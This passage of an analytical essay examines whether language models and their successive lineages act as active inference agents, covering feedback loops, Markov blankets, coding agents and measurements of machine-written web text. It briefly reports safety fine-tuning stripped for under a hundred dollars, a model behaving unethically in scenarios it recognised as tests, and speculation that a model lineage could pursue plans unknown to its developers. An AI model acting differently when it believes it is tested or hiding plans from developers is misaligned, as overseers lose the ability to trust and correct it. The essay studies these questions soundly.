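Kulveit and colleagues rank these from loosest feedback to tightest. Feedback is tighter when it arrives sooner, when successive generations share more of the earlier model's weights, and when a larger percentage of the training data comes from interaction with the world. They call this percentage bandwidth.

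The three measures of a loop's tightness can disagree. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model every week on a small sample of conversations. Feedback comes quickly and the weights largely carry over, but the conversations are a tiny fraction of everything the model has learned from. Suppose the model's text also fills the web and forms a large part of the next pretraining run, a year later, for a network that starts from random weights. The first loop is tighter in its speed and in how much of the weights carries over, but looser in the share of training data that comes from the model. Because tightness involves at least three properties, and Kulveit and colleagues give no way to weigh them against one another, their ranking is reasonable only as a rough guide.

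The forum post has a slightly different list, which includes greater similarity between successive generations and live internet access, which gives a model a faster memory. The post also points out that whether the loop is closed depends on what happens outside an AI system, so it is not an intrinsic property of the system. Two companies could train identical networks, and if one removed all machine-written text from its data while the other kept it, only the second company's network would belong to a loop. If agency requires a closed loop, a language model's agency depends partly on a company's policy for filtering data.

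Kulveit and colleagues expect developers to close the gap deliberately, because customers will pay for models that absorb new information quickly and act independently.

### Why such agents would be atypical

Kulveit and colleagues call language models "atypical" mainly because of this gap between acting and perceiving. In the interview, Kulveit calls pretraining a strange edge case of active inference. The actions come in deployment, after most of the learning is over.

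Language models are also unusual in that pretraining gives them no real equivalent of a fixed prior. Kulveit agreed with Filan about this, though he thought a pretrained model might implicitly move reality a little closer to what it had learned. Fine-tuning provides something closer to a fixed prior. It gives the model beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say, and the user then receives the model's predictions of that assistant's words. Filan doubted that these beliefs go deep, because people had removed the safety fine-tuning from very large models for less than a hundred dollars. Kulveit accepted that they are much shallower than a human's fixed priors. Humans have those priors from the beginning and learn everything else with them in place, whereas developers train a model's predictive machinery first and then try to patch it.

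This concession matters because an animal's fixed priors determine what its actions aim for, as the narrow prior did for the body at 35 degrees. A language model without narrow priors could have active states, and even a closed loop, and still have no particular outcome to bring about. Kulveit says that an active inference system with no built-in preferences would by default try to make its environment more predictable. Whether training could produce that tendency in a language model depends on how training works, not on where the model's boundary lies.

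Kulveit still thinks that models will not remain pure predictors. In the forum post he calls pure generative models a "somewhat unstable subspace" of active inference systems. If a model's outputs affect its later inputs and the loop is closed, he argues, the model tends to leave that subspace and become an active inference system. In the interview he said he had been worried about researchers basing safety proposals on the assumption that language models are only simulators or predictors.

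The claim that pure prediction is "unstable" could mean two things. It could mean that any feedback from a system's own actions stops it from being a pure predictor, which is true but not very informative. It could also mean, as in physics, that small departures from the state grow, as when a pencil standing on its point begins to tip. If one per cent of each generation's training text came from the effects of the previous generation, and that share never changed, no generation would be a pure predictor, but the departure from pure prediction would not grow either.

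Kulveit and colleagues suggest two things that could make small departures grow. One is that developers will strengthen the feedback for commercial reasons. This is plausible, but then the developers are the ones who turn the predictor into an agent. The other is that training itself favours models whose outputs have changed the world of text in their own direction. That would be instability in the full sense, and Kulveit labelled this part of the argument speculative. He adds in a footnote that the resulting system need not be an agent that maximises a utility function, and that it may still be useful to think of it as a simulator.

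### One model, a lineage, or a company?

The weakest step in the argument is its assumption that the same agent acts and perceives. If a company trains a model, deploys it and then trains a new model on the results, the first model acted and the second perceived the results. Similarly, if a farmer plants potatoes in March, loses them to frost and writes this down, and years later his daughter reads the note and plants in April, one can say that the family learned from its mistake. But no one person both planted in March and learned from the note.

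Continuous online learning would avoid the problem, since the same model would act and learn. The other two routes depend on treating successive models as one thing. Kulveit and colleagues recognize this and add that successive models must be similar enough, and have enough representational capacity, to "self-identify" with successive rounds of training.

It isn't obvious why the condition is necessary. The daughter can use a note about March frosts whoever wrote it. If she recognised the field as her own, she would also learn how it behaves when her family plants it. Similarly, a model that recognised an older model as an earlier version of itself could learn how its own sort of output affects people, not only how some chatbot's output did. So self-identification matters to the claim that a model learns about the effects of its own actions, but it seems unnecessary for the more basic claim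 that outputs which change the web also change the next model.

What a model calls itself also doesn't reliably match its ancestry. Kulveit says in the interview that models from other companies have often called themselves ChatGPT, presumably because people wrote about ChatGPT more than any other chatbot, and that the companies try to train this out of them. Calling itself ChatGPT doesn't make such a model part of OpenAI's lineage.

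Leventov, who co-wrote *Predictive Minds*, has made the most developed case that a lineage of models can be an agent. He argues that planning requires a sense of time, which in turn requires a memory of past events. A deployed model stores no such memory, but a lineage has one in the internet, where people record the history of language models in news stories and forum threads. A sufficiently capable model trained on these records could recognise one of these histories as its own. It would also pick up beliefs about the future of its lineage, because people already write about what language models will be doing in 2030. Active inference treats a system's firm beliefs about its own future much as other theories treat goals, so the model's answers would tend to agree with those beliefs. Readers would absorb some of the answers, and a few of the answers would end up in the next model's training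 text.

If developers retrain a lineage of models once a year, it could respond to events only about once a year. Leventov does not find this reassuring, because governments and research communities are no faster. He gives the example of COVID-19, on which societies took one or two years to form well-reasoned and stable beliefs.

The internet is an odd sort of memory for a lineage of models, however, because developers decide what goes into it and when to consult it. They could remove every document about language models from the next training set, which would leave the new model with no history to recognise. Leventov had earlier found it more useful to treat a lineage and its developers as one agent, but later thought the lineage was sometimes worth considering separately because it might act on plans its developers didn't know about.

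If the developers are included, the loop certainly closes. A company releases a model, watches what people do with it, and trains the next one accordingly. It also has preferences about the outcome. But including the developers makes the argument much easier to accept and removes most of its interest, because nobody disputed that companies act, and a dictionary publisher would qualify just as well.

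Kulveit's definition of agency allows all of these answers at once. In the interview he borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which one explains a system by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Kulveit calls something an agent if such a description is short and efficient. "The cat is chasing the mouse" is far shorter than any physical account of the cat. By this standard a corporation can be an agent, and so can its departments and the people in them. He adds that game theory works well for agents at the same level, such as two people or two countries, but that nobody has comparably good mathematics for the relation between an agent and the smaller agents that make it up.

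Evidence could at least bear on this version of the question, which is whether what the lineage "wants" explains the changes from one model to the next more quickly and accurately than what the company wants. For now the company's aims probably explain far more of the changes. For example, hardly anybody needs to attribute wishes to a series of networks to understand why a new model writes better code than the last.

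### Drawing the boundary

Active inference uses the Markov blanket to mark the boundary of an agent, but Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that the blanket cannot settle the matter. The concept comes from Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic reasoning in the 1980s. In a diagram where arrows run from causes to effects, a variable's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

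In one example, a burglar alarm responds to movement. A burglar or a neighbour's cat may cause the movement, a power surge may also set off the alarm, and a neighbour, Gloria, may telephone if she hears it. The Markov blanket of "movement" consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. Once you know about those four, a call from Gloria tells you nothing more about whether anything moved. This is useful for calculating probabilities, but it doesn't imply that the movement is an agent or that the blanket is a physical thing. Every variable in a diagram of these dependencies has a blanket, which can change if somebody adds or removes variables.

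Bruineberg and colleagues call this kind a *Pearl blanket*. They use *Friston blanket* for the kind found in much of the active inference literature, which is a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings. They claim that writers in this literature slide from one to the other. The mathematics supports Pearl blankets. Using a blanket to show where an agent ends requires additional philosophical premises, and the conclusion then depends on those premises.

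If the variable of interest is a language model's weights, their direct causes are the training text and the settings that developers chose, and their direct effect is the output. The blanket also includes the user's prompt and the random draw by which the software picks each token, because the output depends on them too. Kulveit and colleagues name the training text as the sensory side of the boundary, but the prompt belongs there at least as much, and elsewhere in the paper they describe the text of a conversation as part of the model's sensory state. If the unit is instead the whole lineage, each generation's weights go inside, and the blanket has to include the training texts, settings, prompts and outputs of all of them. If the developers go inside too, their choice of settings is no longer on the boundary, but everything they read about their products is. Each of these blankets is correct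 for its own diagram, but none of them gives a reason to prefer that diagram.

The journal printed *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* with 35 commentaries, which disagree with it in opposite directions. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but think it too sharp, and see a continuum between treating blankets as a tool and treating them as real. Another commentary, *There is no "inference within a model"*, argues that neither kind of blanket is suited to settling whether the mind extends beyond the head. Seth and colleagues' position leaves some room for saying that a lineage's boundary is more than a convenience, but one would still have to show that this boundary is better than the others, and the mapping in *Predictive Minds* doesn't attempt that.

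Kulveit writes in the forum post that none of the dynamics he describes requires GPT to be an agent, to have intentions or to pursue goals in the usual human sense. He recommends thinking of the model and the world as a single dynamical system, in which feedback pulls the two towards each other. Described this way, the argument requires the model's outputs to come back as input and training to respond to them, but it does not require a Markov blanket.

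## Loops that close within a conversation or an agent's run

In *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, Kulveit treats the loop as open because a model's outputs come back to it only when developers train a later model. Alec Tschantz, an active inference researcher, replied that in one sense the loop is already closed. A language model observes its *context window*, the tokens it can take into account at one time, and also writes to it, since the software appends every token the model produces. The model's environment is whatever else writes to the window, such as a person typing a reply. On this mapping, the model's sensory states are the tokens in the window, not the text in the training set, and the loop takes seconds.

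Tschantz also answered critics who say that a language model has no prior preferences. He argued that its probabilities over texts could serve as preferences, so that after "The cat sat on" it "wants" to observe "the mat" and acts to bring this about. He imagined a model writing the history of human tool use while an outside process inserts random, improbable tokens. The model reads each inserted token and steers back towards probable text. If the process is predictable and keeps inserting words about bronze, the model moves to the Bronze Age, where those words fit the history it is writing.

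One would expect a passive predictor to behave this way too. Documents in the training text contain typing errors and stray words, and they usually carry on with their subject afterwards, so a network that only predicted the rest of an interrupted passage would give the same probabilities. The only difference in the loop is that software feeds the prediction back to the network as input.

Whether this lowers surprise depends on a setting outside the network, in the software that picks the tokens. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which has only been pretrained, continue 20 web texts. They tracked its *entropy*, the average surprise implied by its probabilities. Entropy stayed roughly flat when the software drew tokens with exactly the probabilities the network gave. As the text went on, entropy fell if the software favoured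 probable tokens more strongly and rose if it favoured them less.

Tschantz cautioned that an organism usually acts on its environment so that the environment produces a preferred observation, whereas a language model writes its observations directly. For the shivering body, this would be like warming the receptors while the core stays cold. One exception is when a model asks a question and the user types the answer the model assigned a high probability, because the returning text then depends on the user.

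Filan raised much the same objection with Kulveit, who largely agreed. Kulveit said the loop closes while the model runs, but what happens there doesn't normally feed into the model's updates, so it resembles a short-term memory that is never stored. He added that pretraining, which has no such loop, is far larger than anything that comes later. He guessed, calling the idea "super speculative", that a system trained only on perception has difficulty learning cause and effect properly afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues therefore count live web search and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt) as minimal versions of a closed loop.

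### A coding agent and a failed test

Tschantz's caveat is much weaker when a model uses tools, because something other than the model writes their results. A coding agent is a language model inside a *harness*, a program that runs the commands the model writes and appends the results to the model's context. According to *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026), the context also contains configuration files that the harness loads at the start, memory files with notes from earlier sessions, and the current session's messages, which the harness compresses or discards as space runs out.

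Suppose a user asks such an agent to repair a function that misreads some dates. The model writes a command to open the file, and the harness appends the file's contents. The model edits the function and writes a command to run the tests. Just before the result appears, it gives "passed" a probability of 0.9 and "failed" 0.1. The harness appends "failed" and an error message that mentions 29 February. The surprise at "failed" is 2.30 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), compared with 0.11 if the tests had passed. The model edits the function again to allow for leap years, and this time the tests pass.

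This is an action-perception loop by any of the definitions above. The files on disk are external states, the commands are active states, and the appended results are sensory states. The model's belief that the function works weakens when it reads "failed", and its edit then changes the files that the next result depends on.

But the edit can't reduce the 2.30 nats of surprise the model has already incurred. It can only affect the surprise of later results, and editing isn't obviously the best way to reduce that. Suppose the tests have a 0.8 probability of passing after an edit, and a 0.01 probability if the model reruns them on unchanged code. The average surprise of the next result then depends on what the model compares that result with.

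| Next step | Compared with an up-to-date forecast | Compared with a fixed 0.9 for "passed" |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same tests on unchanged code | 0.06 | 2.28 |
| Edit the code, then run the tests | 0.50 | 0.54 |

A system that updated its forecasts and chose actions only to minimise surprise would leave the code broken and rerun the tests, because it could predict the result almost perfectly. It would edit the code only if its expectation of "passed" stayed at 0.9 whatever the evidence, just as the body's narrow prior for 37 degrees stays fixed. The table ignores the value that expected free energy gives to reducing uncertainty, which might also favour an edit. So even in a closed loop, prediction error explains the edit only if the system also has a preference for passing tests.

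### Prediction error or reward

Reinforcement learning is a simpler explanation. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a model practises using tools in simulated environments and receives 1.0 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. A badly formatted command ends the attempt immediately with a negative reward. Editing after a failed test often leads to a completed task, so the agent learns to do it whether or not the failure was surprising.

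This kind of training usually ignores how well the model predicted the tool's output. An attempt alternates between tokens the model wrote and tokens the tools returned, and developers typically exclude the returned tokens from the loss because they can destabilise training, according to *VerlTool* (2025). The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) insists on this exclusion, arguing that it is meaningless to reinforce or suppress text the model didn't generate. The model's surprise when a tool returns "failed" therefore isn't counted in the loss. *ECHO* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on the reward alone barely changed how well agents working in a computer's terminal predicted its responses.

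*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (July 2026) takes the opposite view, that a language model has no reward function and is "prediction all the way down". It describes a model's tokens, and what the harness does with them, as actions that close a control loop. It argues that later training gives the model strong expectations, which the model then acts to enforce. On this account, an action is a belief that becomes more probable because the predictor holds it. For example, "I grab that glass of water" is an action if believing it reliably leads to grabbing the glass. A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal, but "The sun will rise" isn't, because the sun will rise whatever the predictor does.

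By this definition, "the tests will pass" is a goal of the coding agent while it gives an edit a 0.8 probability of passing. On a harder bug, where each attempt has a one in ten chance, the agent may keep editing even though "the tests will pass" no longer counts as a goal. The essay concedes this gap for long-term goals, such as an Olympic medal that a young athlete doesn't yet expect to win. It suggests that such a goal is a bias towards a belief, robust enough that other beliefs adapt to it. This bias is very close to a prior preference, and it reintroduces the fixed 0.9.

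The essay's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved unethically about a quarter of the time in scenarios it had identified as tests. According to the essay, the model continues whatever story best fits the setting, whereas a system with stable goals would have behaved consistently. This evidence is weak because a system with stable goals might also behave differently in a setting it took to be make-believe.

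Both explanations of the edit could be right, since reward may have given the model its fixed expectation. Telling them apart would require cases where they imply different behavior, such as a failure the agent already expects. If a user says beforehand that the tests fail, and the agent predicts "failed" with a probability of 0.99, reading it produces a surprise of only 0.01 nats. Coding agents routinely start with tests known to be failing and edit the code anyway, so surprise relative to a forecast can't drive those edits. A fixed expectation still could, because "failed" conflicts with it even when the agent predicted the failure.

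A fixed expectation should show up in forecasts, though. Kulveit told Filan that active inference predicts some wishful thinking by default, because it represents wants and beliefs in the same form. Someone who hopes to meet a friend may see the friend's face in strangers. Similarly, a coding agent with a fixed expectation of success should assign too high a probability to "passed" after its own edits, and a lower one after identical edits in someone else's session. Researchers could check this by comparing those probabilities with how often the tests pass. The result in *ECHO* is slight evidence against such a shift, but averaging over all terminal output could hide a change in the few tokens that report success.

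Another test is whether an unexpected observation changes what the agent does. Engländer (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79 to 81 per cent of runs but used it in only 37 to 50 per cent of cases. If surprise drove these agents, the solution should have attracted them. The result also fits poorly with the reward explanation, because copying the answer is the quickest way to complete the task. It is easier to explain if reward teaches particular habits, since agents that never practised on tasks with the answer available would have no habit of using it. Engländer names the training data as one of three factors that affect the behaviour, along with the available tools and the amount of computation at run time.

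Asvin G. and Lindsey found internal activity in the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B that tracks how unlikely the latest input token was. When they pushed this activity towards higher surprise, the entropy of the model's next prediction rose, meaning the model became less certain about what comes next. They used simple prompts, not agents. Doing the same to a coding agent as it reads a test result, and checking whether it then edits the code, would be a more direct test than any of these.

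### Telling its own tokens from outside ones

A model's overconfidence after its own edits could also have a less interesting cause. The model might write "I have fixed the bug" before it runs the tests. People who write that sentence have often checked, so in the training text it is good evidence that the bug is gone. The model's own sentence is only sampled from its predicted probabilities, but it enters the context like any other text and may raise the probability the model gives to "passed" as the test result.

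Kulveit and colleagues compare this with delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences. In the interview, Kulveit gives the example of a model that invents an expert on some subject. The invented expert becomes part of the context, and the model can't distinguish it from information it was given.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, worked out the problem mathematically. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, each arrangement being equally probable. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices, so in everything it has seen, the opened box contained the prize. Now the model has to choose, without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 or box 2 with equal probability, which is reasonable. But if it then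 treats its choice as it would treat the expert's, it concludes that the prize must be in the box it picked:

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = 1

The right answer is still 1/2. The remedy is to treat the choice as an intervention, written do(·), which carries no information about anything that came before it:

P(prize in box 1 | do(choose box 1)) = P(prize in box 1) = 1/2

A low barometer needle is evidence of low pressure, unless you have just pushed it down yourself. As Ortega and colleagues put it, one can learn only from the effects of one's own actions, not from the actions themselves. Correcting the delusion requires knowing what causes what, because a choice would be informative if it really did determine where the prize was. The delusion also shrinks when the model can observe what the expert knew. A coding agent that has opened the file is therefore less prone to it than the model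 with the boxes, though a file rarely shows everything that will make a test fail.

Chat software inserts a header before each message that marks it as the assistant's (the model's own role), the user's or the system's. The label helps only if the network uses it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put identical texts under each of the three headers in 25 open-weight models. In 13 of them, the internal activity for the assistant's message was distinct from the activity for the other two. Seven of these 13 could also say which messages were their own, and no model could do so without the internal difference. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others. Models stopped claiming their own messages when the researchers edited the activity to remove the difference, and became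 more likely to claim a user's message when the researchers added the difference to it.

The description by Kulveit and colleagues therefore still fits some models much better than others. But the researchers supplied the texts in the experiment, so the difference reflects each message's header, not who wrote it. The comparison also left out tool results, which are most of what a coding agent has to distinguish from its own words.

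Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether models respond differently to their own text. Five models answered the same 20 prompts and then read all the answers. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. For Llama 3.1 70B this held even without headers, while its base version had no gap. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. Post-training thus gives larger models some sensitivity to which text is theirs. Li and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning in a harness produces the internal difference they found, because acting well there requires a model to distinguish its own records. Qwen3.8-27B has the difference and two earlier models with the same architecture don't, so architecture alone can't explain it, but Li and colleagues haven't compared the same model before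 and after such training.

A system can be an active inference agent without knowing its own actions. In the standard version of the theory, an agent has no record of what it did and infers its past actions from what it observed. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compared such agents with others that keep an exact record, ten of each kind, in a small maze and on a grid of nine squares. On the grid, all ten agents without a record first reached the goal in episode 38, and all ten with one in episode 37. Performance then fell for both kinds, more sharply for the agents without a record, before recovering. The tasks made past actions easier to infer, since an agent could always see which square it was on and so could usually work out how it had got there.

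A language model has the opposite problem. Every token it wrote stays in the context until the harness discards it, so it has an excellent record of its actions. But it may lack a reliable way to treat that record as things it did rather than things it found out.

### Learning from its own actions in 2026

Pezzulo and colleagues' objection that others select the data in passive training doesn't apply to reinforcement learning with tools. The model's own commands determine which files, error messages and search results it reads, and the outcome changes its weights. Their claim that current models cannot choose what to attend to, read or ignore is no longer true of coding agents, which choose which files to open. An agent unsure whether a function handles leap years can also run it with 29 February as the input, whereas the reader of the barometer log depended on somebody having already pushed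 the needle.

Yet an organism, on their account, learns by predicting the results of its actions, and language model training usually leaves this out by excluding tool results from the loss. Some researchers have begun to include it. *ECHO* adds a loss for predicting the terminal's output to the usual loss on the agent's own tokens. The trained models became much better at predicting the output in runs by a stronger agent that they hadn't seen. Sometimes a model also got better just by acting and predicting the results, with no program to score its work. This is the closest counterpart so far to the rat that adjusts its whisking by comparing predicted touches with felt ones. The added loss trains the model to predict the terminal's output, but doesn't reward commands for making that output easier to predict. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) reports that training on observations also changes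 how agents explore.

Predicting everything the terminal prints would be wasteful, since some of it is noise. Suppose the output includes a random identification number, and the model gives one of its tokens a probability of 0.01. The usual loss on that token is 4.61, and training will adjust the model to reduce it. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) replaces this loss with one minus the probability, which is 0.99 here and can never exceed 1. It also ignores tokens that the model already predicts confidently, and it trains only on steps selected by how uncertain the agent was about what to do. Engineers thus choose which of these agents' errors matter, whereas an animal's own needs help determine which of its errors do.

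What an agent learns during use is less durable. It can use a discovery while the text stays in the context, and a memory file can carry a note to the next session, but *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* describes these files as static snapshots. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current agents don't explore out of curiosity, because they vary how they sample from a fixed distribution, whereas a curious agent would keep a model of what it is investigating, improve it through interaction and use it to choose its next action. This seems too strong if it means that nothing changes, because a coding agent predicts differently after reading an error message. The paper is right that the weights stay the same in such a run, so the agent revises its beliefs about the program it is working on without becoming better at programming in general.

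Continuous online learning, the tightest of the loops that Kulveit and colleagues described, would remove this limit. The method in *ECHO* makes it more feasible, because a working agent constantly receives terminal output but seldom receives a verified score. However, *ECHO* describes a method for training agents and does not show that any product already learns from its users this way.

These agents still learn from text before they can act, which Pezzulo and colleagues consider the wrong order. Kulveit, on the other side of the debate, gives them some support with his guess about cause and effect. Whether the order matters could depend on how much the agents go on to act and how varied their actions are. A coding agent gets plenty of practice with the effects of changing a file, but none with physical actions such as dropping a cup.

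These loops do not affect the premise about staying alive. If the tests never pass, the user still has a broken program, but the model's next session starts from the same weights.

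## How much model output returns as training data

A coding agent's weights change only when developers retrain it. The *slow loop* is the path from a deployed model's outputs, through the world, into the training data of a later model. In 2023, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* opened with a thought experiment in which GPT overhears human conversations, more and more of which it wrote itself. Researchers have since measured parts of this path, including the share of web text written by language models.

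### Detecting machine-written text

Most of these measurements rely on one of two kinds of detector. Supervised classifiers, such as Pangram, learn from examples labelled as human or machine. Others, such as Binoculars, need no labelled examples. Binoculars runs a text through a pair of language models and compares the surprise of the actual words with the surprise expected if a language model had chosen them. Human writers tend to pick words to which models assign lower probability, so an unusually unsurprising text probably came from a model.

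Both kinds make mistakes, which matter a good deal when most pages are human. The share of pages that a detector flags depends on the true share θ, on its sensitivity (how often it catches machine text) and on its false-positive rate (how often it flags human text):

flagged share = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × false-positive rate

Researchers who know the two error rates can solve this for θ. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, did so with a more elaborate statistical model. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that developers use to pretrain language models. To estimate the false positive rate, they ran an open version of Pangram on pages archived before 2022, when models had written almost nothing on the web, and counted every flag as an error. It flagged 4.5 per cent of the early English pages and 28.5 per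 cent of the early pages that mixed English with another language. To check whether these flags were errors, they gave 20,100 early pages to a commercial version of Pangram. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged.

Sensitivity is harder to measure, because nobody has a labelled collection of machine-written web pages. The open version caught about 72 per cent of samples in benchmarks of fully machine-written English that it had not trained on. At these error rates, the detector would flag only 26.8 per cent of pages if the true share were 32.8 per cent, so correcting for the errors raises the estimate.

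For other languages the correction is large and less certain. The open version caught only 36 per cent of non-English machine text on a benchmark that covers few of the languages in the sample and uses text from 2023-era models. If it actually catches half of such text on the web, the same flags would imply a share of roughly 12 per cent instead of 17. Two other errors lower the estimate. Any early page that a model wrote counts as a false positive, and the two detectors tend to miss the same texts, so the statistical model treats these shared misses as strong evidence of a human author.

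### How much of the web is machine-written

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24 per cent of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The figure was about 2 per cent at the start of 2023, then rose by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled the same archive and used the same open detector. They flagged 10 per cent of English pages in July 2026, whereas Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8 per cent for pages wholly in English a month later. Pew did not correct its figure for detector error, which explains some of the gap. But correcting it with a sensitivity of 72 per cent and Pew's false-positive rate of around 1 per cent would raise it only to about 13 per cent. Sensitivity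 alone could explain the whole gap only if Pew's setup missed about seven in ten machine-written pages.

The two teams also prepared the text differently. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text of each page and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters, which removed about two-fifths of the archive's captures. Pew used the page's whole body text and set its own threshold for flagging a page. The Pew Research Center reports that its detector agreed with a commercial one on 96 per cent of pages, but the two would agree on about 90 per cent by chance, because both classify most pages as human. Running the commercial detector that made almost no errors on early pages over a random sample of 2026 pages would be a direct test. Visokay and colleagues used it only on early pages and benchmarks because they had to pay for it by the word. Until then, any estimate from a tenth to a third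 is defensible for English.

Estimates for new pages are higher and agree better with one another. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, grouped English pages from the Internet Archive by the month it first saved them and ran a detector on the longest paragraph of each page. By mid-2025, about 35 per cent of newly published sites were machine-written or machine-assisted. A year later, Pew also found 35 per cent among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, although only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date.

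The highest figures come from Graphite, a marketing agency, which counts only articles and lists. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite ran 55,400 English pages through three detectors. The share of new articles that were primarily machine-written was 35.9 per cent a year after ChatGPT's release and 48 per cent after two years, and has stayed at around half since early 2025. Graphite's earlier analysis, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, used one detector and gave shares on average 3.3 percentage points higher.

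| Pages measured | Date | Machine-written or machine-edited |
|---|---|---|
| All crawlable pages with enough text | August 2026 | 24% |
| The same, English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| English pages, uncorrected count | July 2026 | 10% |
| English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Newly archived English pages | mid-2025 | 35% |
| New English articles and lists (mostly machine-written) | early 2025 to March 2026 | about 50% |

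Graphite's plateau is compatible with the faster growth that Visokay and colleagues report. If half of all new articles are machine-written every year, the machine-written share of the whole web still rises as new pages are added to the old ones. All of these figures are far below a 2022 Europol estimate that models would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2026, cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

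The share of model output in a new model's training data depends on which pages its developers choose. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by how many other well-linked domains link to them. Models had written or edited 11.6 per cent of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union, and 27.5 per cent in the least central, which includes hair salons and dog-walking services. The share was 29.5 per cent for .com pages and about 6 per cent for .edu and .gov pages. Weighting every page by its domain's prominence would lower the overall share only from 24 per cent to between 16 and 21 per cent.

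### What developers keep

Developers filter a crawl before they train on it, mainly for quality and duplication, and they could also remove machine-written pages. Suppose 32.8 per cent of a developer's English pages are machine-written, and the developer drops every page that the open version of Pangram flags. At the measured error rates, about 12 per cent of the remaining pages would still be machine-written. The filter would also discard 4.5 per cent of the human pages, and more than a quarter of those that mix English with another language. It cannot distinguish the output of a company's own models from that of other models.

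Developers also add machine-written text on purpose. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small language models partly on about 15 million synthetic documents (some 11 billion tokens) that they generated with six models from five developers. Dolezal and colleagues expect the spread of machine text on the web to have little effect on the stages after pretraining, because developers mostly use newly generated data there.

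Synthetic text returns a model's output to training but gives the next model no information about that output's effects, because no reader has acted on it and it has changed nothing in the world. A developer who fills half of a dataset with synthetic text has therefore still not closed an action-perception loop. At most, a human or a program has checked the text for quality, which is closer to the scoring in reinforcement learning.

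User conversations, by contrast, include both the model's words and what a person did with them. If a chatbot suggests a way to free a jammed printer and the user replies that the paper came out in shreds, the transcript records an action and its consequence. OpenAI and Anthropic both let users of their consumer chatbots choose whether the company may train on their conversations. But permission to use conversations does not show how many a company uses, or whether it trains on the user's replies or only on improved versions of the model's answers. If it uses only the answers, the next model is not trained on the report of shredded paper.

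### How long the text takes to return

Kulveit and colleagues assumed in 2023 that developers trained a new generation of models about once a year. Collecting the text takes much less time. Common Crawl takes a snapshot of the web roughly every month, which typically takes about 13 days. Most of the delay comes from preparing the data, training the network and testing it before release.

By 2026 the large developers were releasing models every few months, but frequent releases do not necessarily shorten the slow loop, because several releases can share one pretraining run and differ only in later training. The age of a model's web data depends on its training cutoff, which can be much earlier than its release date.

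The delay also affects how much machine-written text a model is trained on, because the share is rising quickly. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 11 per cent of pages were machine-written in January 2025 and 24 per cent in August 2026. A model released in the autumn of 2026 whose training data ended in January 2025 would have been trained on less than half the current share. Developers can also pool old snapshots with new ones. If a developer drew equally on every period from January 2019 to August 2026, the machine-written share would be about 6 per cent.

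A developer can shorten the delay without a new pretraining run, at least for text that it selects and adds late in training. Tice and colleagues took a network that had already processed 550 billion tokens and trained it on one billion more, half of them from synthetic documents about AI. This extra training changed the network's behaviour about as much as adding such documents throughout pretraining.

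### Whether people pick up models' words

Detectors look for text that a model wrote or edited, so they miss any influence models have on how people write, another effect that Kulveit and colleagues listed.

On pages dated after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues counted several writing habits that readers associate with language models. Their word list has 27 entries, including "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal". They also counted sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y".

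| Uses per 10,000 words | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2023 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| Commas before the last item of a list | 34.0 | 42.6 | 55.5 |
| Words that models favour | 11.9 | 21.4 | 26.0 |
| "Not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

They report that the favoured words more than doubled and that "not just X" nearly tripled. Much of both increases depends on the first column, whose pages had to be dated and at most a few months old, so there cannot have been many. Measured from the second half of 2023, the favoured words rose by about a fifth and "not just X" by about a quarter. The rise in em dashes is better supported, since they were more than two and a half times as common after 2025 as before 2024.

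Even the rise in em dashes does not show that people have changed how they write. If human writers still use 4.2 per 10,000 words, as in late 2023, and machine-written pages make up 35 per cent of the total, those pages would need about 24 per 10,000 words to produce the overall rate. That is nearly six times the human rate, but it is plausible given how often models use em dashes. A study of how models influence people's language would have to use writing or speech that certainly came from people, and compare those who use chatbots with similar people who don't. Unscripted speech would be a good choice because a speaker cannot paste a chatbot's answer into it.

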